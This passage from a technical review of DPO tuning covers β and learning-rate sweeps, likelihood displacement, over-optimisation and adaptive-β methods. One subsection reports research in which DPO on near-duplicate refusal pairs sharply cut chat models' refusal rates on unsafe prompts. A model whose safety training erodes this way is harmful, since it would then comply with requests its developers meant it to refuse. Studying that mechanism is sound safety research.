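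For the 4B model, the setting that led after 600 updates also finished best, but copying the best setting from the 1.7B model would have given nearly the maximum regret. For the 3B and 8B Llama models, the setting that finished best was already leading after 400 updates, about 20% of the run. For the 1B Llama model, it didn't take the lead until update 1,400, but choosing the leading setting at update 400 would have given a regret of only 0.15.

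The predictions don't improve steadily. For the 1.7B model on UltraFeedback, the correlation for the chat ranking was 0.08 after 96 updates and 0.72 after 144. Early checkpoints are therefore better for discarding weak settings than for picking the best one. Training nine settings for 30% of a run and finishing the best two would take as much compute as about 4.1 full runs instead of nine, excluding evaluation. These checkpoints came from runs whose learning rate followed a full-epoch schedule. Short runs with their own schedules would reduce the learning rate to zero much sooner, and the resulting ranking might differ.

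Automatic search can reduce the compute needed a little further. Mahadik and colleagues simulated several search algorithms on surfaces fitted to the results of their finished runs. With two runs at a time, over the time eight full runs take, the most consistent method, conformalised quantile regression, beat random search by 0.08 to 0.16 on the standardised chat score. When the budget allowed only about two full runs, no method was detectably better than random choice.

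### β over a wider range

Other sweeps cover the values of β that the main grid omits. Qu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on UltraFeedback with standard DPO and a fixed learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

| β | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2% |
| 0.05 | 10.4% |
| 0.1 | 8.7% |
| 0.3 | 8.3% |
| 0.8 | 6.6% |
| SFT model, no DPO | 6.8% |

With β at 0.8, DPO produced no measurable improvement. AdamW, the optimiser used, cancels most of β's effect on the first steps, so the difference between β values must come mainly from how soon pairs stop contributing to the gradient. Qu and colleagues' training statistics for β = 0.01 imply an average margin of roughly 46 nats over most of the run. At β = 0.1, a pair with that margin would keep only about 1% of its weight in the gradient, so training would slow down long before margins grew that large.

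Every run in the table used the same learning rate, so the results don't show that a β of 0.01 is better than 0.1 in general. A higher learning rate might have suited the larger values of β. Tuning one setting at a time, which is common, has the same problem. For instance, *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) first searched for the best β at a fixed learning rate, then for the best learning rate at that β. This procedure can miss the best pair if the best β depends on the learning rate.

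Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about small values. Its sweep on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, covered β from 0.01 to 0.99. The best value was 0.1, and smaller values made the model worse than it was after SFT. The playbook says a lower β keeps the model closer to the reference, which reverses the standard convention, and concludes that fitting the preference data matters more than staying close to the reference. Under the standard convention, the same result suggests that smaller values made the model worse because the pull towards the reference was too weak.

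Several differences could explain the conflict. Hugging Face used APO-zero, a method related to DPO whose loss treats the chosen and rejected answers separately, and measured results on reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks instead of chat win rates. Longer runs might also need a larger β to stop the model from drifting too far. But in Mahadik and colleagues' study the longer Dolci runs did best with the smaller β, so run length can't be the whole explanation.

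The playbook also recommends trying learning rates 5 to 20 times smaller than the one used for SFT. Mahadik and colleagues used an SFT rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the DPO rates that performed best across all benchmarks were between 4 and 75 times smaller. The recommended range is a reasonable place to start a search, but the best rate for their 14B model was well outside it.

### Studies that found almost no effect

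Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found that β and the learning rate hardly affected accuracy. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy was 89.72% with β at 0.1, 89.75% at 0.2 and 89.69% at 0.5. The largest gap is about 24 examples in a development set of about 40,000, which is well within chance variation. The learning rate mattered only slightly more, with accuracy of 89.75% at the best of three rates and 89.61% at another.

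The task explains most of this. Each preference pair consisted of the correct label and the incorrect one, so DPO was learning a decision that SFT had already taught the model from the same examples. The paper's loss also has no reference model, so β only rescales the gap between the two labels and doesn't hold the policy near a starting point. A model that writes whole answers can drift in far more ways than one that chooses between two labels.

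In other cases the measure is too coarse to detect an effect. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) tuned a model on nursing notes with β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. The averages were 14.2, 14.0 and 14.1, each with a spread of about 2.9. The paper names 0.05 as the best balance, but the differences are too small relative to the spread to show that any of the three values is better. The similar averages also don't show that the three models would write equally good notes.

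### Numerical precision and the learning rate

Two papers can report different learning rates for the same model because their software stores the weights differently. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) found this in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* while looking for a way to tune the learning rate with less compute. A language model is a stack of similar layers called transformer blocks. Chen et al. trained only the last block at several learning rates, then scaled the best rate to predict the best one for the full model.

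The best learning rate fell in proportion to $1/k$ with weights in a 32-bit format, where $k$ is the number of blocks in training, and in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ with updates applied directly to weights in the 16-bit format BF16. For training all 16 blocks of a model, the rate that suits the last block alone should be divided by 16 with 32-bit weights and by 4 with BF16 weights.

Rounding causes the difference. BF16 stores only two or three significant digits, so very small updates are lost to rounding. Halving the learning rate halves the size of each update and also roughly halves the share of updates that take effect, which cuts progress to about a quarter. For each step to reduce the loss by about the same amount regardless of the number of blocks in training, $k$, the learning rate $\eta$ must keep $k\eta$ constant in 32-bit training and $k\eta^2$ constant in BF16, which gives the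 two scaling rules. For a given model, the best learning rate was also higher in BF16 than in 32-bit, especially for DPO.

Two of the tests used DPO, one on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with β = 0.1 and one on OLMo 2 7B with the length-normalised loss at β = 5. Both roughly fitted the rules. In the main results, the best learning rate is the one with the lowest training loss. The losses within each test are comparable because β was fixed, but the learning rate with the lowest loss may not produce the best answers.

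The rules apply to the number of blocks being trained within one model, not to comparisons between models of different sizes. Depth alone couldn't explain the tenfold drop in the best chat learning rate from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B, because under the steeper rule the larger model would need ten times as many blocks.

Numerical precision might explain some of the differences in ranking. Mahadik and colleagues trained the 0.6B and 1.7B models on Dolci with ordinary data parallelism, and the 4B, 8B and 14B models with ZeRO-3, a memory-saving mode of the DeepSpeed library. The rankings reverse between these two groups. DeepSpeed normally keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, while under ordinary data parallelism this depends on how the developer loads the model. The paper lists BF16 precision for all the runs, which is possible with or without a master copy. If the small models had no master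 copy, they would have needed higher learning rates for that reason alone. Even then, precision wouldn't explain why the settings ranked differently on the two 8B models, both trained with ZeRO-3.

### Batch size and epochs

Most recent experiments use batches of 128 pairs and a single epoch, including those in Mahadik et al., Qu et al., Pan et al. and *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025). This convention makes the studies easier to compare, but it doesn't show that the values are good ones.

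*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends 32 to 128 pairs per batch, warning of noisy gradients below that range and diminishing returns above it, but shows no experiment. The clearest measurements are for reward models, which *WorldPM* (2025) reports kept improving with larger batches, up to 40,000 examples per batch. The number of updates was held constant, so the larger batches also used more data. In DPO on a fixed dataset, by contrast, doubling the batch size halves the number of updates.

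*SmolTulu* (2024) found that a 135-million-parameter model scored better on GSM8K and another reasoning benchmark with a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size, but better on HellaSwag and IFEval with a lower one. If this pattern also holds for DPO, changing the batch size alone could alter which benchmarks improve.

Some tasks benefit from more than one epoch. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) used DPO with LoRA and β = 0.1 to train two 14-billion-parameter models to forecast events. Accuracy levelled off at the fifth epoch for one model and the fourth for the other. Feng and Yang got their best results after five to nine epochs of DPO. Both tasks have answers that are right or wrong, so these results are a poor guide to open-ended chat, where the model can keep fitting the pairs after its answers have stopped improving.

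Hugging Face varied the dataset from 2,000 to 340,000 pairs and found stable performance overall, but beyond 100,000 pairs SmolLM3 got worse when it reasoned at length before answering. More data also means more updates, so the sweep doesn't show whether the extra pairs or the extra updates were responsible. A developer could separate the two effects by training on a small dataset for several epochs and on a large one for a single epoch, with the same number of updates in both.

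## Experiments in which DPO's training signals improve while the model gets worse

A DPO run normally logs the loss, the margin and the share of pairs that the policy orders correctly. All of these can improve while the model gets worse. In likelihood displacement, the chosen answers become less probable during training. In over-optimisation, the model's answers improve for a while and then get worse as the policy moves further from the reference model. Validation loss is therefore a poor guide to when a run should stop, as it is for choosing between runs.

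### How both answers can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin. It falls when the chosen answer becomes more probable, but it also falls when both answers become less probable and the rejected one drops faster. Suppose the policy starts out identical to the reference model and divides its probability between a chosen answer, a rejected answer and everything else:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Everything else |
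|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Outcome 1 | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Outcome 2 | 20% | 2% | 78% |

Both outcomes make the chosen answer ten times as probable as the rejected one, a margin of 2.3 nats. At β = 0.1, both lower the loss from 0.693 to 0.585. But in the second outcome, the model writes the chosen answer half as often as before and usually writes something that no annotator has rated.

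Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the loss has fallen but the average log-probability of the chosen answers is lower than before training. They call it benign if the probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. In *DPO-Shift* (2025), the average log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell on held-out test data as well as on the training pairs.

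A margin can also come almost entirely from the rejected side without displacement in this strict sense. In *ACPO* (2026), which trained models that take images as well as text, standard DPO ended with an implicit reward of about +2 for chosen answers and −25 for rejected ones. The chosen reward rose early in training and then fell back. But if these rewards follow the usual formula, a positive value means that the chosen answers were still more probable than under the reference model. The margin of 27 does not show how each reward changed, so the two are worth logging separately.

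### Similar pairs and where the probability goes

Earlier researchers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long answers, large datasets or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues tested whether it could happen without most of these factors. They trained each model on a single prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement, with one chosen and one rejected answer, each a single token long. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

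| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Spelling variants of Yes |

Displacement was harmless in the last row because the model still agreed with the statement. In the other rows, the chosen and rejected answers meant nearly the same thing, and some of the probability went to an answer with the opposite meaning and some to spelling variants of the chosen token. The chosen token also lost probability in models that had not been through SFT, and when IPO replaced DPO.

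The cause is the way a language model scores tokens. It summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden state, and multiplies this by a vector $W_z$ for each possible next token $z$. Training on one pair moves the hidden state towards the chosen token's vector and away from the rejected token's. For any third token, Razin and colleagues proved that

$$\text{change in } \log\pi(z\mid x) = k\,\langle W_z,\; W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}}\rangle + c$$

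where $k$ is positive and neither $k$ nor $c$ depends on $z$. Imagine that a single direction runs from negative to positive, with Yes at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2. Preferring No to Never moves the hidden state by −1 − (−2) = +1, towards the positive end. That raises the score of Yes and lowers the scores of both No and Never. (Training also adjusts the tokens' own vectors, which partly protects the chosen one.)

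For longer answers, the theory leads to a similarity score for each pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and trained on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The log-probability of the chosen answers rose in the sets with low scores and fell further as scores increased in the others. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. However, pairs with high CHES scores often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one, so the score partly reflects length and the experiment doesn't isolate similarity of meaning.

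### A model that learned to refuse less

The same mechanism can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt. A judge model ranked refusals above compliance, and a reward model broke ties. For over 70% of prompts both answers were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another.

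After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety can't explain the result.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores reversed the effect, and refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. A more varied set of answers with human labels also avoided the problem. Iterative DPO generates two answers per prompt and ranks them in every round. When the model already behaves well on most prompts, this tends to produce the near-duplicate pairs that cause the problem.

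### Pushing down answers that are already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found a different route to displacement. A model turns scores into probabilities that must add up to one. Suppose it could adjust every score freely. A gradient step of size η that pushes down answer $l$ lowers its score by $\eta(1-\pi_l)$ and raises the score of every other answer $i$ by $\eta\,\pi_i$. The most probable answer therefore gets the largest boost. With η = 1 and four possible answers:

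| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89% | 74% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 20% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Lowering the probability of D, which the model almost never wrote, nearly halves the probabilities of B and C and shifts the lost probability to A. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of A instead raises the probabilities of all the others. The effect is therefore worst when the model would rarely write the rejected answers, as is typical when people or other models wrote the dataset.

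DPO also pushes the chosen answer up. If both answers were single tokens and every score could move freely, this upward push would exactly cancel the squeezing, and the chosen token would always gain. This simple case therefore can't account for Razin and colleagues' one-token results, which they explain by tokens sharing a hidden state. In longer answers, the texts soon diverge, so the upward and downward pushes act in different contexts and no longer cancel.

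Ren and Sutherland tracked log-probabilities during DPO in Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs. The log-probability fell for the chosen answers, the rejected answers and paraphrases of both. They also recorded the model's most probable token at each position in the chosen answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Probability was shifting towards tokens that were already likely, which may explain why long DPO runs can produce repetitive text.

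Their remedy is to run SFT on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected answers are no longer improbable when DPO starts. Before DPO, the model trained this way was slightly worse than one given ordinary SFT, winning 47% of comparisons against it. After four epochs of DPO on both models, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. By epoch six, these figures had fallen to 67% and 54%.

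*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the same squeezing in Pythia-410M, and especially severe suppression of answers that were already improbable. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to downward pushes that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and proposes an optimiser that penalises sharp curvature.

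Squeezing and the displacement caused by pairs of similar answers call for different precautions. Using newly generated answers reduces squeezing, because the model is likely to write them, but it doesn't prevent displacement. The refusal experiment failed even though it used the model's own answers.

### When a fall in the chosen answers is harmless

Some displacement is a mathematical consequence of the usual recipe. Rafailov and colleagues point out in their 2024 study of over-optimisation that developers often run SFT on the chosen answers first, so these answers resemble samples from the reference model. For such samples,

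$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

which can never be positive. Any policy that differs from the reference model must on average give the reference model's own samples a lower log-probability. When they plotted win rates against the size of this fall, quality first improved and then declined. A moderate fall accompanied learning, and only a large one accompanied damage.

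Whether a fall does harm probably also depends on the task. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) suggests that general instruction-following rewards many styles and goals at once, so learning it spreads probability away from the reference model's most probable answers, including the chosen ones. Learning preferences about factual correctness should instead concentrate probability on fewer answers. This hypothesis fits the results reported in practice. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to worsen mathematics and reasoning, and notes that such problems have few correct responses. In chat, a model that loses one good answer still has many others.

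### Adding a likelihood term

The usual remedy adds an SFT loss on the chosen answer. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where α sets the weight of the new term, also called the negative log-likelihood (NLL) term. Outcome 2 in the first table no longer has the same loss as outcome 1, because it makes the chosen answer less probable.

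Pang and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on GSM8K problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and they paired correct solutions with incorrect ones to make 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The results after one round were:

| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions only | 65.2% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |

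The log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during training without the SFT term and rose with it. The margin grew in both runs, so it didn't reveal that the run without the term would finish 11 points behind. SFT alone made the incorrect solutions more probable along with the correct ones. Doing SFT first and DPO afterwards didn't help either, so the two losses had to be used together.

Lanchantin and colleagues added the term, also with a weight of 1, to online and semi-online DPO on mathematics problems. It improved neither the validation reward nor the variety of the model's output. They explain that the chosen log-probabilities hadn't fallen much without the term, so it had little to correct. Answers also tended to be shorter, because dividing by length gives each token of a short answer more weight.

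Both results can be right because one experiment trained on more outdated pairs than the other. Pang and colleagues generated their pairs once per round and trained for up to 5,000 updates of 16 pairs each, or 80,000 pairs in total. Late in the round, the model had probably become unlikely to produce many of the incorrect solutions, and lowering their probability further causes squeezing. Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed the generating model at least every 100 updates of 64 pairs each, or 6,400 pairs, so their rejected answers always came from a recent version of the policy.

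The experiments also differed in other ways. Lanchantin and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model and an Adam ε of 10⁻⁴, which shortens the steps when gradients are small and may itself have limited the fall. Testing the term at several synchronisation intervals, with everything else fixed, would show whether the age of the pairs is the cause.

In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the term helped by stopping the fall in refusals, but filtering out similar pairs worked better, raising refusals further. The term is most worth trying when training makes many updates on fixed pairs, correctness matters, and the logged log-probabilities of chosen responses fall steeply.

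### Over-optimisation within a single epoch

Over-optimisation first became familiar in reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it with a second, fixed reward model that stood in for human judges. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the score from this second model rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then declined. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit and generates no text during training, so it wasn't obvious that it would over-optimise too.

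Rafailov and colleagues tested this with the Pythia summarisation runs described earlier. Each run made one pass through 92,000 pairs in batches of 128, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset at four intermediate checkpoints and at the end of training. They repeated the runs with IPO and with SLiC, a related method that stops pushing a pair apart once its margin is large enough.

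Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased for all three losses. Runs with the smallest values of β, which allow the most KL, did best about a quarter of the way through the epoch and then got worse while KL kept growing. The best checkpoint was at about update 180, shortly after learning-rate warmup ended at update 150. With so few checkpoints, the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later, but more than half of the training in each of these runs made the model worse.

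Model size also affected over-optimisation. The 1-billion-parameter model reached higher KL at the same β, had lower win rates and got worse almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none with IPO, plausibly because IPO sets a fixed target for the margin.

The formula from the reinforcement-learning study fitted these results. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and constants $a$ and $b$ estimated from the data,

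$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

which peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The data therefore support a hump without singling out this formula. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, so the exact position of any peak is uncertain.

Rafailov and colleagues also found the hump with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data, so it isn't unique to Pythia or to summaries. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes such curves as common among methods of this type. None of these experiments shows how much KL is safe for a new dataset. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* criticises earlier work for not examining how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support.

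The decline did not show up in the usual training statistics. For DPO, neither the loss nor the share of correctly ordered pairs had a clear relationship with win rate. For IPO there seemed to be a weak relationship, but only because larger models both fitted the pairs better and wrote better summaries. It disappeared within each model size.

Length was part of the problem. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well an answer's length alone predicted its implicit reward, and found the strongest link for the smallest model and for tight KL budgets. Penalising length in the loss did not remove the hump, so the models must have been exploiting other features too.

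A deeper cause is that the preference pairs leave most of the policy undetermined, as in the earlier example where probability moved to an answer that nobody had rated. Rafailov and colleagues reproduced this with a small recurrent network that chose paths through a tree. After DPO on one preference between two paths, much of the probability had moved to paths absent from the data, whether β was 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. Repeated runs with the same settings moved it to different paths.

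These results affect how developers should compare values of β. If a run with a small β peaks early and one with a large β peaks late or not at all, comparing only the final checkpoints favours the large β, even though the small one might have done better had its run stopped sooner. Evaluating a few checkpoints from each run separates the effect of β from that of training length and needs no extra training.

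### A sweep in which margin and logic diverged

Pollanen reported a larger mismatch between training signals and ability. He trained Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from the base model and trained LoRA adapters on only 800 pairs, in 200 updates of four pairs each. Pollanen then scored the models on 14 probe questions covering logic, arithmetic, formatting, negation and resistance to false claims. Each score is the log-probability per token of a correct answer minus that of an incorrect one, so a positive score means that the model favours the correct answer.

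Mistral's average logic score was positive only within a narrow band of β values, at +0.16 for β = 0.008, +0.04 for 0.010 and +0.15 for 0.012. It was −0.06 at 0.009, inside the band, and negative everywhere outside it, with a low of −0.65 at 0.001. Across the 13 LLaMA-2 runs, the DPO margin and the logic score had a correlation of −0.91. Pollanen concludes that choosing β by the margin can select models with impaired reasoning.

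The band is weaker evidence than it first appears because logic had only three probes. At β = 0.010, their scores were −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62. One probe was positive at every β, another was never positive, and the third was positive only at β = 0.001. Mistral therefore got one of the three logic questions right throughout the supposed band, and got two right only at β = 0.001, where its average score was lowest.

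The logic score also varies with the random seed. Five runs at β = 0.006 had a standard deviation of about 0.13, nearly as large as the highest score in the band, +0.16. The broad rise from about −0.6 at the smallest values of β to around zero near 0.01 is too large to attribute to noise, and five runs at β = 0.01 (the baseline for a separate test of lowering β midway) averaged +0.29. The results therefore support a gradual improvement near 0.01, but not sharp changes between neighbouring values of β.

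GSM8K results also support the contrast less than Pollanen suggests. Mistral's accuracy on this grade-school mathematics benchmark peaked at β = 0.02, just above the band. The paper describes the logic scores there as strongly negative, but its table gives −0.02, which is close to zero.

The correlation of −0.91 in LLaMA-2 is strong, but it may reflect a slight but steady decline in a model that fails the logic questions throughout. Pollanen calls that model's logic profile flat, and in a separate test its score stayed negative at three values of β even when the learning rate varied twentyfold. In Mistral, the correlation between margin and logic was +0.27, so the reversal doesn't hold for every model even in this study.

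### Whether the logged margin includes β

How to interpret the correlation also depends on what Pollanen's "margin" measures. The paper calls it the preference margin that training optimises, but gives no formula. It may be βΔ rather than Δ, because DPO software commonly logs the difference in implicit rewards. The table shows what the Mistral figures would imply in that case.

| β | Reported margin | Δ if the reported margin is βΔ (nats) |
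|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.4 | 2,800 |
| 0.001 | 3.1 | 3,100 |
| 0.01 | 5.3 | 530 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 83 |

On this reading, smaller values of β generally moved the policy further, as theory predicts for AdamW, the optimiser Pollanen used. But 2,800 nats is very far to move in 200 updates, more than 9 nats per token for a 300-token answer. If the reported margin is instead Δ itself, the policy moved a sixth as far at β = 0.0005 as at 0.1. That is also hard to explain, because AdamW cancels most of β's effect on the size of early steps. The first reading seems somewhat more likely, though the paper doesn't make clear which is correct.

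The meaning of the correlation depends on whether the margin is Δ or βΔ. If it is Δ, the correlation suggests that LLaMA-2 got worse at logic as the policy separated the pairs further. If it is βΔ, and LLaMA-2's margins followed Mistral's pattern, the policy moved least in the runs with the highest margins, and the correlation would point to the opposite cause. Ranking runs by βΔ across a 200-fold range of β would also repeat the mistake of comparing their losses.

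The conference version of the study, *Capability Traps in DPO*, reports the sharp fall in logic for only one of the three models. It advises developers to test several abilities directly and to repeat runs in sensitive regions. That advice holds however Pollanen calculated the margin, because even a correctly scaled Δ measures only how far training has separated the answers in the dataset. Pang and colleagues' margins grew just as steadily in the runs where the model learned less mathematics.

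## Tests of methods that adjust β automatically

If the best β depends on the data, a rule that adjusts β in response to the data during training might find it without a sweep. β-DPO changes β from batch to batch, and ε-DPO changes it from pair to pair. Other methods alter the loss or the reference model instead. Most of these methods beat plain DPO in their developers' tests, but plain DPO was often tuned less thoroughly, and nearly every method adds settings of its own.

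### β-DPO

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) first tested whether the best β depends on how much the two answers differ in quality. Their "low gap" data were the original pairs in Anthropic's HH dataset. For the "high gap" data, they kept the chosen answers but replaced the rejected ones with generally worse answers from a fine-tuned Pythia model. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33% on the low-gap pairs, but a larger β helped on the high-gap pairs.

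They argue that pairs of answers close in quality are informative and justify large updates, while a small β leads to overfitting on pairs where one answer is obviously better. However, the two datasets also differ in who wrote the rejected answers, so the gap in quality may not be the only cause.

β-DPO turns this observation into a rule. At each update:

1. For every pair in the batch, compute the difference in implicit reward, $M_i = \beta_0\Delta_i$, where $\beta_0$ is a starting value, normally 0.1.
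2. Update a running average $M_0$ and a running standard deviation of these differences.
3. Keep 80% of the pairs, drawn at random with weights that fall off on a bell curve around $M_0$.
4. Set β for the whole batch from the average difference $\bar M$:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1+\alpha\,(\bar M - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

5. Take an ordinary DPO step with this β.

With α = 0.6, a batch whose average is 0.5 above the running average gets a β of 0.13, and a batch 0.5 below it gets 0.07. The filter in step 3 removes outliers on both sides, both pairs the policy already separates widely and pairs it orders so badly that the label may be wrong. A pair three standard deviations from the average has about 1% of the weight of a pair at the average.

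Wu and colleagues also tried a separate β for each pair. When 40% of the data were high-gap pairs, this gave a win rate of 16.8%, compared with 29.2% for plain DPO and 34.9% for the batch version. One possible reason is that the formula, as written, gives a negative β to any pair whose difference is more than 1/α below the running average, and training then favours the rejected answer. Averaging over a batch makes a negative β unlikely, but it also makes the adjustments smaller. If the differences have a standard deviation of 2, the average of 64 random pairs has a standard deviation of 0.25, so at α = 0.6, β typically changes by about 15%.

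The two parts of the method contributed differently at different model sizes. These are win rates on HH, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Method | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| Changing β only | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| Filtering only | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| Both (β-DPO) | 30.2% | 57.1% |

For the small model, most of the gain came from filtering, which doesn't change β. The gains from filtering alone and from adjusting β alone are both close to the noise. When Wu and colleagues fixed $M_0$ at 5, 7 and 10, the win rates were 55.6%, 53.2% and 56.8%, with no obvious pattern.

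### ε-DPO

In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee and colleagues choose β for each preference pair by estimating the effect that a slightly smaller value, β/(1 + ε), and a slightly larger one, β/(1 − ε), would have had. When β and ε are both 0.01, these values are about 0.0099 and 0.0101.

Training separate models at a slightly lower and a slightly higher β would take far too much compute, so the method approximates them using token scores that DPO already computes. Moving the policy's scores slightly further from the reference model's imitates a lower β, and moving them slightly closer imitates a higher one. If the lower-β model would favour the chosen answer more than the current policy does, and the higher-β model would favour it less, the pair gets the lower β. If the opposite holds, the pair gets the higher β, and otherwise its β stays the same.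 The average of these values over the batch becomes the starting β for the next update.

A little algebra shows what this test measures. For small ε, a pair gets the lower β when

$$\Delta > K_w - K_l$$

where $K_w$ and $K_l$ add up the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model at each token position of the chosen and rejected answers. The rule therefore mostly lowers β for pairs with a large positive margin. But the sums grow with length, so a long chosen answer can raise β even when the margin is positive. One of Lee and colleagues' examples fits this. Its chosen answer is about three times as long as the rejected one, and β goes up despite a clearly positive margin.

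β-DPO does roughly the reverse, raising β when margins are large. Lee and colleagues argue that confusing pairs deserve a stronger training signal and that β-DPO weakens it. Two nearly opposite rules have thus both beaten plain DPO, which is a reason to doubt that either explanation is complete.

The change in β over time may matter more than its differences between pairs. At ε = 0.01, the value chosen for both models in the main test, β differs by at most 2% within a batch, but the changes accumulate across updates. If the share of pairs whose β is lowered is 50 percentage points larger than the share whose β is raised, β falls to about a tenth of its starting value over 470 updates, roughly one pass through UltraFeedback. The main effect of ε-DPO could then be to lower β for every pair as training proceeds. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a larger ε made both KL and the win rate rise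 faster, which is consistent with this.

### Other ways to reduce tuning

Kruzhilov's centred-softplus loss makes the size of the first step independent of β, but a developer still has to choose both β and the learning rate. Length normalisation puts β on a per-token scale, so one value should transfer better between datasets with short and long answers. Khorasani and colleagues multiplied a standard β of 0.05 by the median answer length, which gave β values of 18.2 for HelpSteer3 and 13.6 for HelpSteer2. This avoids a new search only if 0.05 was a good choice.

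Their main proposal adds two things to the loss. The first is a margin that grows with how strongly annotators preferred the chosen answer, rated $k$ = 1, 2 or 3. The second is a scale $q(x)$ for each prompt, meant to reflect how uncertain its labels are. In the version without length normalisation, the sigmoid receives

$$\frac{\beta\Delta - \tau k}{q(x)}$$

in place of βΔ, where τ sets the size of the margin. Since $q$ lies between 0.5 and 2, a β of 0.05 effectively ranges from 0.025 to 0.1. To learn $q$, they train five pilot models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and measure the margins on the remaining fifth. A small network then learns to predict a larger $q$ for prompts where these margins fall short of the target, and a smaller one where they exceed it.

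On 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with fixed margins won 54.8% of comparisons with plain DPO. Adding length normalisation raised this to 56.6%, an increase within the uncertainty, and adding the learned scale raised it to 65.3%. These results all come from a single training seed. The pilots took 1,133 updates in total, about 7.5 times the 150 updates in each DPO run they were meant to improve on.

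Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, address likelihood displacement. They add a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the two answers near its starting value:

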